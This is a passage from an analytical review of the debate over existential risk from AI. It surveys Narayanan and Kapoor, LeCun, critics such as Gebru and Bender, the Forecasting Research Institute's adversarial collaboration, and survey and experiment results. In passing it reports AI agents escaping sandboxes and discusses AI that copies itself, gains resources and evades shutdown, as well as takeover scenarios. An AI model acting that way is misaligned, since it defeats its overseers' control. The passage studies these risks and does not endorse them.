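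But resilience works best against harms that a society can survive many times. If an attacker had to get past four independent safeguards that each stopped 70 per cent of attempts, only 0.8 per cent of attempts would succeed (0.3⁴). That would be an excellent record against fraud. But if all 800 would-be attackers in the earlier example of engineered viruses tried, six or seven would succeed. For that sort of danger, the number of people able to try also matters.

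The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow economic change but not their conclusions about safety. He thinks AI is abnormal because it gains dangerous abilities that even its developers don't foresee, and that this may justify keeping some products off the market. In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker does not have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and the history of electricity in factories provides little evidence about that.

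They also concede that restricting access might help briefly. Their larger objection is that governments choose restrictions because burdening a few companies is easier than funding defences across a whole society. They call US resilience efforts so far underwhelming, which is also a problem for their own position. If governments are too slow to build the defences, the choice in practice may be between restrictions and very little protection.

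Making powerful models widely available would help prevent a few companies from gaining too much power, but Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that, if they are wrong, it could also make a superintelligent AI harder to contain. They advise governments to begin with measures that help in either case, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, and to proceed cautiously with measures like wide release and be ready to change course.

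### The refinement of November 2026

Since then they have paid more attention to the possibility of very rapid progress. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation called STABL and placed its outlook on a chart that plots how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society against how seriously they take the obstacles that slow its effects.

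Many heads of AI companies take AI's potential seriously but not the obstacles to realizing it. Kapoor and colleagues put some of the industry's harshest critics in the same quadrant, because those critics also assume that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. People in the opposite quadrant see the obstacles but want to preserve existing professions and rules. The "missing" quadrant is for people who take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. For example, even if AI discovers drugs faster, clinical trials will still take years, so Kapoor and colleagues would ask whether regulators could make testing faster without making it less safe.

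They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI automates the research that produces better AI. In a 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called the speed of progress in AI methods "not directly relevant" to AI's impacts. STABL now plans to measure progress towards self-improvement, partly to get early warning of those impacts. The change is smaller than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accepted in the 2025 essay that capabilities would probably increase indefinitely.

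Kapoor and colleagues still doubt that self-improvement is close. They argue that AI has advanced rapidly on tasks whose results are easy to check, but much less on open-ended ones. In the team's first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier AI agents produced. The result counts against claims that AI can already do a scientist's whole job. It is weaker evidence of how long AI will remain unable to do so, and the team plans to repeat the tests with each generation of models.

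The largest change is in what they ask of institutions. In the 2025 essay, they said that people could keep control without drastic policy interventions. In the 2026 announcement, they still argue against panic, but they call for "dramatic institutional change" and broad resilience.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, rejects the label itself. It accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Gradual growth can be deceptive. If AI made 0.1 per cent of an economy's important decisions this year and the share doubled annually, it would make only 6.4 per cent after six years but would reach 100 per cent in the tenth. The reply also suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right for the opposite reason. It argues that AI is so unusual that the United States cannot risk slowing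 its own defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the remaining dispute is about whether AI will be able to do everything a person can, including managing other AIs. If it can, many of the obstacles to diffusion would shrink. A hospital has to retrain its doctors to use AI, but a new company staffed almost entirely by AI would have few people to retrain. It would still need customers, permits and physical equipment, so diffusion would take time. The hardest question for both sides is probably how much time those remaining obstacles would give governments.

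### LeCun and the limits of today's methods

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, and his public disagreement with them has grown sharper. He has "zero concerns" about human extinction, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). On 12 October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, according to the Korean-language report *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026).

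One of Yann LeCun's oldest arguments is that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate. He and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in 2019 that humans have this desire because they evolved as social animals competing to survive and reproduce. They argued that AI has no such history, so it would seek to dominate only if somebody gave it that aim.

This is a good answer to the claim that clever machines will naturally become ambitious, but it does not address the argument from instrumental convergence, which applies even to an AI with no natural ambition.

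LeCun responds that engineers can design the objectives. He wants to build systems that search for actions which achieve a given goal while obeying fixed constraints. A kitchen robot, for instance, could have a built-in rule against swinging its arm near people while it holds a knife. People worried about catastrophe would ask whether anyone can write enough rules, and whether the robot would recognise every situation in which they apply. But engineers could at least inspect the constraints if they were explicit.

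Current language models do not work this way, since developers shape their behaviour through training and rewards. This part of LeCun's case is therefore more reassuring about the systems he hopes to build than about those already on sale. In Seoul he said that developers can also fine-tune language models so that they don't give dangerous answers. Narayanan and Kapoor share his doubts about superintelligence, but they call training against misuse "extremely brittle" and think this weakness is probably impossible to fix.

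LeCun also doubts that language models can lead to superintelligence. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he said in July 2026 that he considers them a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI Labs. A world model predicts how an AI's surroundings will change, including as a result of the AI's own actions. A child who has never carried a full glass of water can similarly guess what will happen if it tips. LeCun thinks an AI needs this ability to predict in order to plan in the physical world, and that it will not gain it by learning mainly from text.

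Some of his earlier claims about language models are now out of date. In lectures in 2023 he argued that errors must build up because the models produce an answer one small piece at a time. If each piece has a probability *e* of taking the answer irreversibly off course, an answer of *n* pieces stays correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 in 1,000, that probability is 37 per cent for 1,000 pieces and about 1 in 22,000 for 10,000 pieces. The formula is correct, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models can check their work and go back, and they now solve difficult problems with very long chains of reasoning.

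LeCun has adjusted his position accordingly. In Seoul, 박 reports, he said AI merely reproduces existing human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. Those exceptions matter because AI research consists largely of mathematics and software. Someone could agree with him that language models will never make good household robots and still worry that these models will help invent their successors. His own research programme also aims to supply the abilities he says are missing. If it succeeds, the limits of language models will no longer be reassuring, and his case will depend on whether people can control the new systems.

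LeCun expects a long contest in which defenders keep up. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used AI to extract the reasoning from podcast interviews, including one with LeCun and one with Yampolskiy. LeCun argued that a person's own AI assistant would block manipulative AI much as a spam filter blocks spam. He also expected new techniques to spread quickly through the industry, so no developer would keep a decisive lead. In his separate interview, Yampolskiy in effect replied that mistakes by a spam filter are tolerable. He compared controlling a superintelligence permanently to writing the most complex software ever made and keeping it free of bugs for a century, with no second chance after a failure.

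Koçak and colleagues find that the two men both consider extinction unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today. They disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from failures. LeCun said in Seoul that AI advances gradually in many separate fields, so an all-powerful system cannot appear suddenly. If he is right, people should have many chances to correct smaller failures, which supports his view that they could recover.

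LeCun has applied the same reasoning to recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment. He blamed leaky sandboxes, meaning flaws in the closed environments where developers run agents (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). That may well explain how the agents got out, and better sandboxes would help. Bengio is more concerned with why training produced agents that tried to get out. The incidents also show that some leading companies failed at what LeCun considers ordinary engineering.

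LeCun told the Seoul audience that with suitable safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. Aircraft makers must satisfy a regulator before their planes can carry passengers, and Bengio is asking for a similar licensing system for frontier AI. LeCun opposes calls to slow AI development, but his comparison only works if someone sets and enforces standards of that kind.

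### The charge that talk of doom is marketing

Gebru and Bender argue that stories about powerful digital minds help companies avoid responsibility for the harms of AI. In March 2023, they and two co-authors responded to an open letter that called for a pause on giant AI experiments. They wrote that the harms come from what people and companies do with AI today, and pointed to exploited workers, the use of other people's data without permission and the concentration of power.

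Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, extends the criticism to the term "artificial intelligence". She traces it to a 1955 grant proposal, where it served to join several unrelated projects and attract funding. She argues that the term still makes programs for folding proteins, playing chess and matching photographs sound like a single technology. Progress has weakened this point somewhat, since one language model can now translate, write software and do mathematics. The argument for serious concern also does not depend on the word "intelligence", because it can be stated in terms of what systems do.

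Some critics also argue that fear of AI makes the product look more powerful. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) describes technology leaders who present superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people able to make it safe. That story would help a company seeking investors or friendly regulation. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) gives an example of a politician using the same language. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump proposed calling frontier AI "super intelligence" and told world leaders that whoever won it would win. Sinha argues that panic about rogue machines and hype about miraculous ones both misdirect public concern.

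The charge that warnings of catastrophe are marketing holds both that the people giving them don't believe them and that the warnings help AI companies. There is good evidence against the first claim. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his shares in the company would have vested, so he had no stake in raising its value. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent. His colleague Samuel Marks said that senior staff at AI developers were generally more worried than junior ones. Bengio is a university professor and also has no frontier model to sell.

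Sincere warnings can still be convenient for an employer, so none of this disproves the second claim. That claim is hard to test because a warning may help a company by impressing investors with the power of its product, or hurt it by frightening them and inviting strict laws. LeCun also has an interest, since his company will benefit if people come to see language models as a dead end. Such motives are a reason to check an argument carefully, but they do not prove it wrong.

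Other writers think outright dismissal is a mistake. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, writes that predictions of imminent superintelligence can't easily be dismissed as the ramblings of charlatans, because pioneers of the field and people with impressive forecasting records take them seriously. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that left-wing critics who mock AI are leaving decisions about its future to the right. He quotes OpenAI employee Joshua Achiam, who calls this a generational mistake.

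Many of these critics would not accept Narayanan and Kapoor's view either. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) see no tenable middle ground between recognising AI's harms and making room for its responsible use. Watters (2026) rejects the "normal" label in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk to educators. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help useful AI spread, and that spread is much of what these critics hope to resist.

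### Does fear of extinction distract from present harms?

Even sincere and well-founded warnings could take up attention that other problems need, so the distraction argument does not depend on anyone's motives. O'Donovan, Stilgoe and the rest of the UCL survey team argue that the field of AI safety has put speculative, long-term risks ahead of harms that are more immediate and fall unequally on different groups. They object that a few company leaders and famous scientists dominate the debate, and want policymakers to work on the risks that already concern the public. *Nature* made a similar demand in a 2023 editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* examines as an example of how critics push existential risk aside.

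Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of this argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Each person took part in only one experiment. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

In each experiment, some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI threatening humanity's existence. Others read about immediate harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how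 large their impact would be.

If talk of extinction distracts people from immediate harms, those who read about it should have rated these harms as less serious. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on average ratings. The adjusted *p*-value is roughly the probability, corrected for the number of tests, of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference.

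| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
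| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made participants think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment increased it. Participants also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

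One result does fit the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and even if none of the effects were real, three or four of 69 tests would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. After correction for the number of tests, the result narrowly missed that threshold, and the larger third experiment found a small effect in the opposite direction. The earlier result was probably due to chance, although the third experiment included no Britons and so could not repeat the British half of the test.

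The study is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people forget about bias or misinformation. It doesn't show what years of such coverage would do, or how long the effects last. More importantly, participants could give every danger a high rating, while governments and funders have to divide limited money and time among them. If a foundation has $10 million for AI research and gives $8 million to work on rogue AI, only $2 million remains for work on discrimination, even if everyone on its board cares deeply about both. A parliament with time for only one AI bill also has to choose.

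To test that version of the argument, researchers would have to find out whether money for safety research came from work on present harms or from donors who would otherwise have funded something unrelated to AI. They would also have to compare the laws governments passed with those they would probably have passed if nobody had mentioned extinction. Hoes and Gilardi did not design their experiments to answer either question.

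A duty to report serious AI incidents would serve both sides, because it would help regulators find discriminatory software as well as agents that escape control. Other laws would require a choice between their goals. A ban on open-weight models might keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, but it would also strengthen the few large companies whose power Gebru and Bender already consider one of AI's main harms.

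## Why debate has not brought the two sides together

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts argued for months and barely changed each other's minds. Some readers thought the superforecasters might not have taken in the case for worrying about AI, because participants also had to debate nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Other readers suspected that the experts had spent too long among people who agreed with them. In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people, who debated only AI.

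### Eight weeks of argument about AI

The new project was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and look together for evidence that would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 22 people took part. Eleven were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the tournament and argued well for that estimate. Nine of these were superforecasters. The other 11, the concerned group, were AI safety researchers and generalists whom the Institute expected to put the chance above 10 per cent. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, had recommended or approved the members of the concerned group.

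The Institute picked these people because they disagreed, so their initial disagreement is not evidence about experts in general. The project could only test whether long argument would resolve it.

The sceptics read a series of essays on AI risk, and most of them questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Both groups debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with an opponent, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31.

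They estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The Institute defined such a catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI that permanently seized power but left billions of people alive and working would not count.

| Estimate | Sceptics | Concerned |
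|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean at the start | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean at the end | 0.46% | 23.8% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. Argument therefore changed estimates even less than the medians suggest. Some sceptics raised their estimates and others lowered them, and the sceptics' mean fell.

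The two groups disagree even when the question includes disasters that leave some people alive. When the Institute asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of humanity within five years, the medians were 32 per cent for the concerned group and 1 per cent for the sceptics.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main problem either. At the end, participants listed the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups' lists largely matched. Both said, for example, that killing everyone is hard, that evidence for the danger is mostly theoretical, and that nobody knows how to solve alignment. A concerned participant with the alias Yael summed up the sceptics' case as "Extinction looks conjunctive", meaning that many things would all have to go wrong, and the opposite case as "Non-extinction looks conjunctive". But people can list an argument without appreciating its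 strength, and some participants still complained that the other group had misunderstood them.

Such results are common in adversarial collaborations. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of scholars who had taken part in one reported that somebody had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer. Some of these scholars had run studies together and learned when each side's theory held, but nobody can run a study to test predictions about the year 2100.

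### How a crux works

Since the participants couldn't observe the outcome they disagreed about, they looked for cruxes, meaning questions with earlier answers that would change their estimates. Let D be an AI catastrophe by 2100 and C an event that will or won't happen by 2030. A person's estimates should fit this formula:

P(D) = P(C) × P(D|C) + P(not C) × P(D|not C)

P(D|C) is the probability of D if C happens. In the formula, a person's overall estimate is the average of the estimates they would hold in each case, weighted by how likely they think each case is.

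Suppose C is the discovery that an AI can copy itself, obtain resources and avoid shutdown. Ewa, who is worried about AI, gives C a 40 per cent chance. She would put the risk of catastrophe at 35 per cent if C happened and 10 per cent if it didn't. Finn, a sceptic, gives C a 10 per cent chance. He would put the risk at 1 per cent if C happened and 0.02 per cent if it didn't.

Ewa: 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 20 per cent

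Finn: 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.9 × 0.0002 ≈ 0.12 per cent

Ewa and Finn are now about 20 percentage points apart. If discovery C is made, Ewa's estimate rises to 35 per cent and Finn's to 1 per cent, so both are more worried, but the gap grows to 34 points. If a few years pass without it, the gap shrinks to about 10 points.

However, that is true only in percentage points. Ewa's estimate is currently about 170 times Finn's. It will be 35 times his if C happens and 500 times his if it doesn't. So if C happens, the gap will widen in percentage points but narrow as a ratio. Rosenberg and colleagues scored their cruxes on a logarithmic scale because they think a move from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 to 18 per cent.

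The formula also helps explain why two reasonable people can leave a debate without changing their minds, because each can believe that the other's estimate will move towards their own over time. Finn thinks C is unlikely, so he expects Ewa's estimate to average 12.5 per cent by 2030 (0.1 × 35 + 0.9 × 10). Ewa expects Finn's to average about 0.4 per cent, more than three times what it is now. Neither expects their own estimate to rise or fall on average, because it already reflects both possibilities.

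### The cruxes they found

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The Institute turned 33 into questions for ten-minute forecasts and four into questions for longer ones. These are the median answers on six of them:

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
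| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| AI causes two disasters with rising death tolls | 5% | 17% | 0.25% | 1.3% |

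Each number is a separate median, so the rows don't fit the formula exactly. The numbers are also unstable. The concerned group's median risk for the kind of deadly disaster in the last row was 37 per cent in a ten-minute forecast, rather than 17.

The question in the first row, about tests by METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation, would reduce disagreement most, though not by much. It was the best crux for reducing disagreement in 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. In one pair, Yael put the risk of catastrophe at 22.9 per cent and a sceptic with the alias Blake put it at 0.2 per cent. If testers found the dangerous abilities, Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5 per cent and Blake's to 0.22 per cent. If they didn't, Yael's would fall to 19.4 per cent and Blake's would hardly change. Given how likely each thought the finding was, Rosenberg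 and colleagues expected the answer to remove about 5 per cent of the pair's disagreement, or roughly one percentage point.

Part of the reason is that someone whose estimate is 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect much alarming news. If they thought there was a 20 per cent chance of later raising their estimate to 1 per cent, their present estimate would have to be at least 0.2 per cent. The year 2030 is also a long way from 2100, and the participants may have missed better questions. People may also picture different events when they read the same question. When asked about an AI that resists being turned off, a worried person might imagine one defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a harmless laboratory fault that technically meets the definition.

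The median member of each group would not change their estimate at all if the US economy grew by 4 per cent a year until 2030, or if the US government required companies to test AI systems before deploying them, although both topics are popular in public debate. If the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2070, however, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about AI, eight would become less worried, and four would not change their minds. Some would take such growth as proof that people could control very powerful AI, and others as proof that it had arrived.

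### Closer views over a thousand years

A participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes and a longer period. The Institute drew up a list of bad outcomes from AI: human extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average well-being falling below 4 on a scale of 10. Participants then estimated the chance that one of these would happen in each period.

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
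|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None of them by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

The last row implies a 40 per cent chance of severe harm for the concerned group and 30 per cent for the sceptics. (Medians need not add up, so the sceptics' three periods come to almost 40.) The Institute changed the outcome as well as the period, so these similar figures do not show that the groups differ only about when the danger will come. Measured as a ratio, most of the agreement comes from counting disasters that humanity would survive. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider list of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high, and extending the period to a thousand years reduced the ratio to 1.3.

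It would not be surprising, either, if people with no idea what the year 3000 will be like gave similar answers.

The two groups still differ over timing. Both thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work (the sceptics put the chance at 90 per cent and the concerned at 88). But when asked in what year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said never.

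In follow-up interviews and written comments, sceptics explained why AI might be very capable yet have little power. Some important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and robots might lag far behind software. Societies might also decide not to use the AI they had built. The median sceptic gave a 20 per cent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4 per cent for the concerned group. Someone who expects humans to stay in control for four more centuries can also expect them to find and fix many problems in that time.

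### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Unlike most AI researchers, the sceptics in this project had spent weeks reading about AI risk. Field argues that much of the profession's scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it.

Field's survey of 111 AI researchers and engineers found two clusters of belief. People with the *controllable tool* view tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn them off, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. People with the *uncontrollable agent* view tended to agree that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

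The two clusters of belief are tendencies more than camps. Field linked two beliefs when their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one belief accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. Some respondents held one belief from each cluster, calling catastrophic risks overstated but still wanting researchers to be concerned about them. The groups' average answers were also fairly close on whether drives for self-preservation will emerge, at 3.71 out of 5 for safety researchers, 3.35 for academics and 3.36 for industry staff.

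Field also asked how well respondents knew technical terms. According to the paper's abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, but this is a mistake. In the detailed results, 21 per cent knew the idea "well" or "a fair amount", and 63 per cent had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16 per cent who knew a little. At least 37 per cent had therefore heard of it, and the true figure is higher if any of the 63 per cent knew the name.

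Respondents who knew the safety literature were less sceptical. Of those familiar with *scalable oversight* (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the others. Respondents familiar with instrumental convergence also tended less to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

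Reading about safety may make people worry, but people who are already worried are also more likely to read about it. Someone who finds the idea silly has little reason to learn its vocabulary. The safety researchers in the sample make it even harder to tell whether reading causes worry, because they are worried and know the terms from their work. About 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and about four of them agreed that people can always turn AIs off. If the 26 included all ten or so safety researchers and none of them agreed, the share among the other 16 would be 25 per cent. That is much closer to 41 per cent, and in a group of 16 the remaining difference could easily be chance.

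The 10 per cent response rate could also have created some of the pattern. If sceptics who had studied and rejected the arguments were tired of the subject and didn't reply, the sceptics who did reply would look less well informed than sceptics in general. Field acknowledges that sceptics may have been less inclined to answer, but nobody knows whether the informed ones were especially likely to refuse.

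People can know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51 per cent agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what the term describes. Gaps in vocabulary are also normal among specialists. Forty-one per cent of respondents had at most heard of Markov random fields, a standard tool in machine learning.

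If ignorance were the main cause of scepticism, reading the arguments should reduce it. Field tested this by giving each respondent one of four short texts at random and asking them to rate their beliefs before and after reading it. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology: an excerpt by Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and part of *Situational Awareness*, a vivid account of the near future by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the effect did not clearly differ between texts.

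Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The adversarial collaboration is a tougher test, since its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it and barely changed their minds. But most of them were superforecasters who had already thought about AI in the tournament, and a machine-learning researcher meeting the arguments for the first time might respond differently. Ignorance of the arguments probably explains some of the scepticism in the profession, but it can't explain why people who know them well enough to state them on their opponents' behalf are still sceptical.

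### Facts, forecasts and values

Koçak and colleagues looked for the source of the disagreement in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, a science and technology show, up to March 2026. Several AI models broke each guest's argument into separate claims and sorted these by type. They then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one and looked for claims that could not both be true.

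Often one disagreement depends on another. According to the analysis, if LeCun and Yampolskiy settled whether AI will advance gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, they would also settle four other disagreements between them. Koçak and colleagues use *root* for a disagreement that doesn't depend on any other. The table compares the guests' root disagreements with what they talked about.

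| Type of claim | Share of all claims | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Two thirds of the root disagreements were about causes or forecasts, only one in nine was about values, and the rest were about definitions. Pessimists typically said that AI would acquire abilities and aims its makers had not foreseen. Optimists said that people design AI and can therefore leave out the drives that would make it dangerous.

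The topic partly explains the low figure for values. Almost everyone thinks extinction would be terrible, so guests had no reason to argue about it. They might have disagreed much more over how long humanity should delay new medicines in order to make AI a little safer. Speakers also leave many values unstated, and the AI models had to infer more than 40 per cent of the value claims in the data. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts either. But Rosenberg and colleagues, who worked with live participants for two months, also found that people disagreed mainly about what AI will do and how societies will respond.

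In principle, evidence can settle disagreements of this kind. Koçak and colleagues worry that they could harden into conflicts of identity before it does.

### Jobs, loyalties and starting points

People often suspect that experts believe what their employers need them to believe. Safety researchers rely on grants from funders who think AI is dangerous, and engineers are paid to build it. Field's results by profession offer a little evidence on this, and it is mixed. Industry staff were the most likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, as the theory predicts. But they were also the least likely to say that safety work wastes time, with an average of 1.86 out of 5, compared with 2.14 for safety researchers. With fewer than 20 industry staff in the sample, neither result means much. Self-interest also doesn't easily explain the views of superforecasters, who have no obvious stake in AI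 and are among the most sceptical groups.

There is better evidence that people trust their own side. Among questions with answers by 2030, the most informative for sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and the most informative for the concerned group was whether leading alignment researchers would become less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about researchers said that such a change would not affect their estimate at all. One of them, alias Gus, reasoned that people who thought so differently, and so unconvincingly, would not become a better guide by changing their minds.

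Each group gives weight to changes of mind among people it trusts. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is less likely to be tribal loyalty than a reasonable inference that those people have probably learned something important. But the two groups trust different people, so an announcement that would reassure one would not reassure the other.

The groups also begin from different comparisons. Many of the sceptics started from how slowly the world usually changes, while the concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. People with such different starting points can continue to disagree even when they interpret new evidence the same way. Suppose Ewa and Finn learn something they both consider ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Ewa's estimate of the risk rises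 from 20 to 71 per cent, but Finn's rises only from 0.12 to 1.2 per cent. Finn would need three independent discoveries of this strength to go above 50 per cent, and by then Ewa would be almost certain of catastrophe.

The two sides also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Sceptics tended to distrust theoretical arguments with many steps and wanted to see dangerous behaviour in the real world. Blake compared the fears to those about the Y2K computer bug. The concerned participants gave such theoretical arguments more weight and thought past experience was a poor guide to a technology without precedent. While the evidence is thin, the side without the burden of proof wins by default, so each side has a reason to put that burden on the other.

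Many of the sceptics considered their own low estimates worryingly high. Gus called a 1 per cent risk "a high risk". Another wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1 per cent chance of AI killing 60 per cent of humanity as to a 25 per cent chance, because both were "too damn high".

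## What the evidence says on the disputed points

People can already observe some of what the two sides dispute, including how fast AI is improving, whether AI systems act against their developers' intentions, and whether institutions react in time. The past two years have produced plenty of evidence on these points, but none of it measures the probability of extinction, and the two sides usually explain the same event differently.

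### How far and how fast capability grows

LeCun calls language models a dead end, while Christiano sees a real chance of superintelligence within a year. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report, and most answers on this point were closer to LeCun's view. TechSpot reports that 76 per cent thought adding computing power and data to current models "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the report's reasons for doubt: existing systems struggled with long-term planning, could not learn continuously and had no structured memory of past events.

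The 76 per cent figure may come from far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which themes to answer. Only 36 per cent answered the questions for *AI Perception vs. Reality*, one of the report's chapters. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the figure comes from about 170 people. *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* points out that two thirds of all respondents were academics and 19 per cent worked in companies.

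It is also hard to say whether the doubters have turned out to be right. Since the survey, developers have made models much better at mathematics and programming by training them to reason at length. The doubters could call this a new method, which would mean that scaling alone was not enough, while a critic could call it the same kind of network with more computing power. Someone who doubts that scaling is enough can also still expect other methods to succeed.

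AAAI (2025) gives a historical reason for the profession's caution. AI went through several "winters" after researchers promised too much, and those who remained learned not to speculate about the future. Their caution about AGI doesn't imply confidence about safety, as the same chapter, which Vincent Conitzer and Stuart Russell led, describes current alignment methods as very fragile and questions whether any of them is the right approach.

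Other people have made forecasts precise enough to check. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared the results for 2025 with predictions from 421 people surveyed by the AI Digest. Most respondents had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three quarters thought there was more than a 10 per cent chance that machines able to outdo people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

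| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
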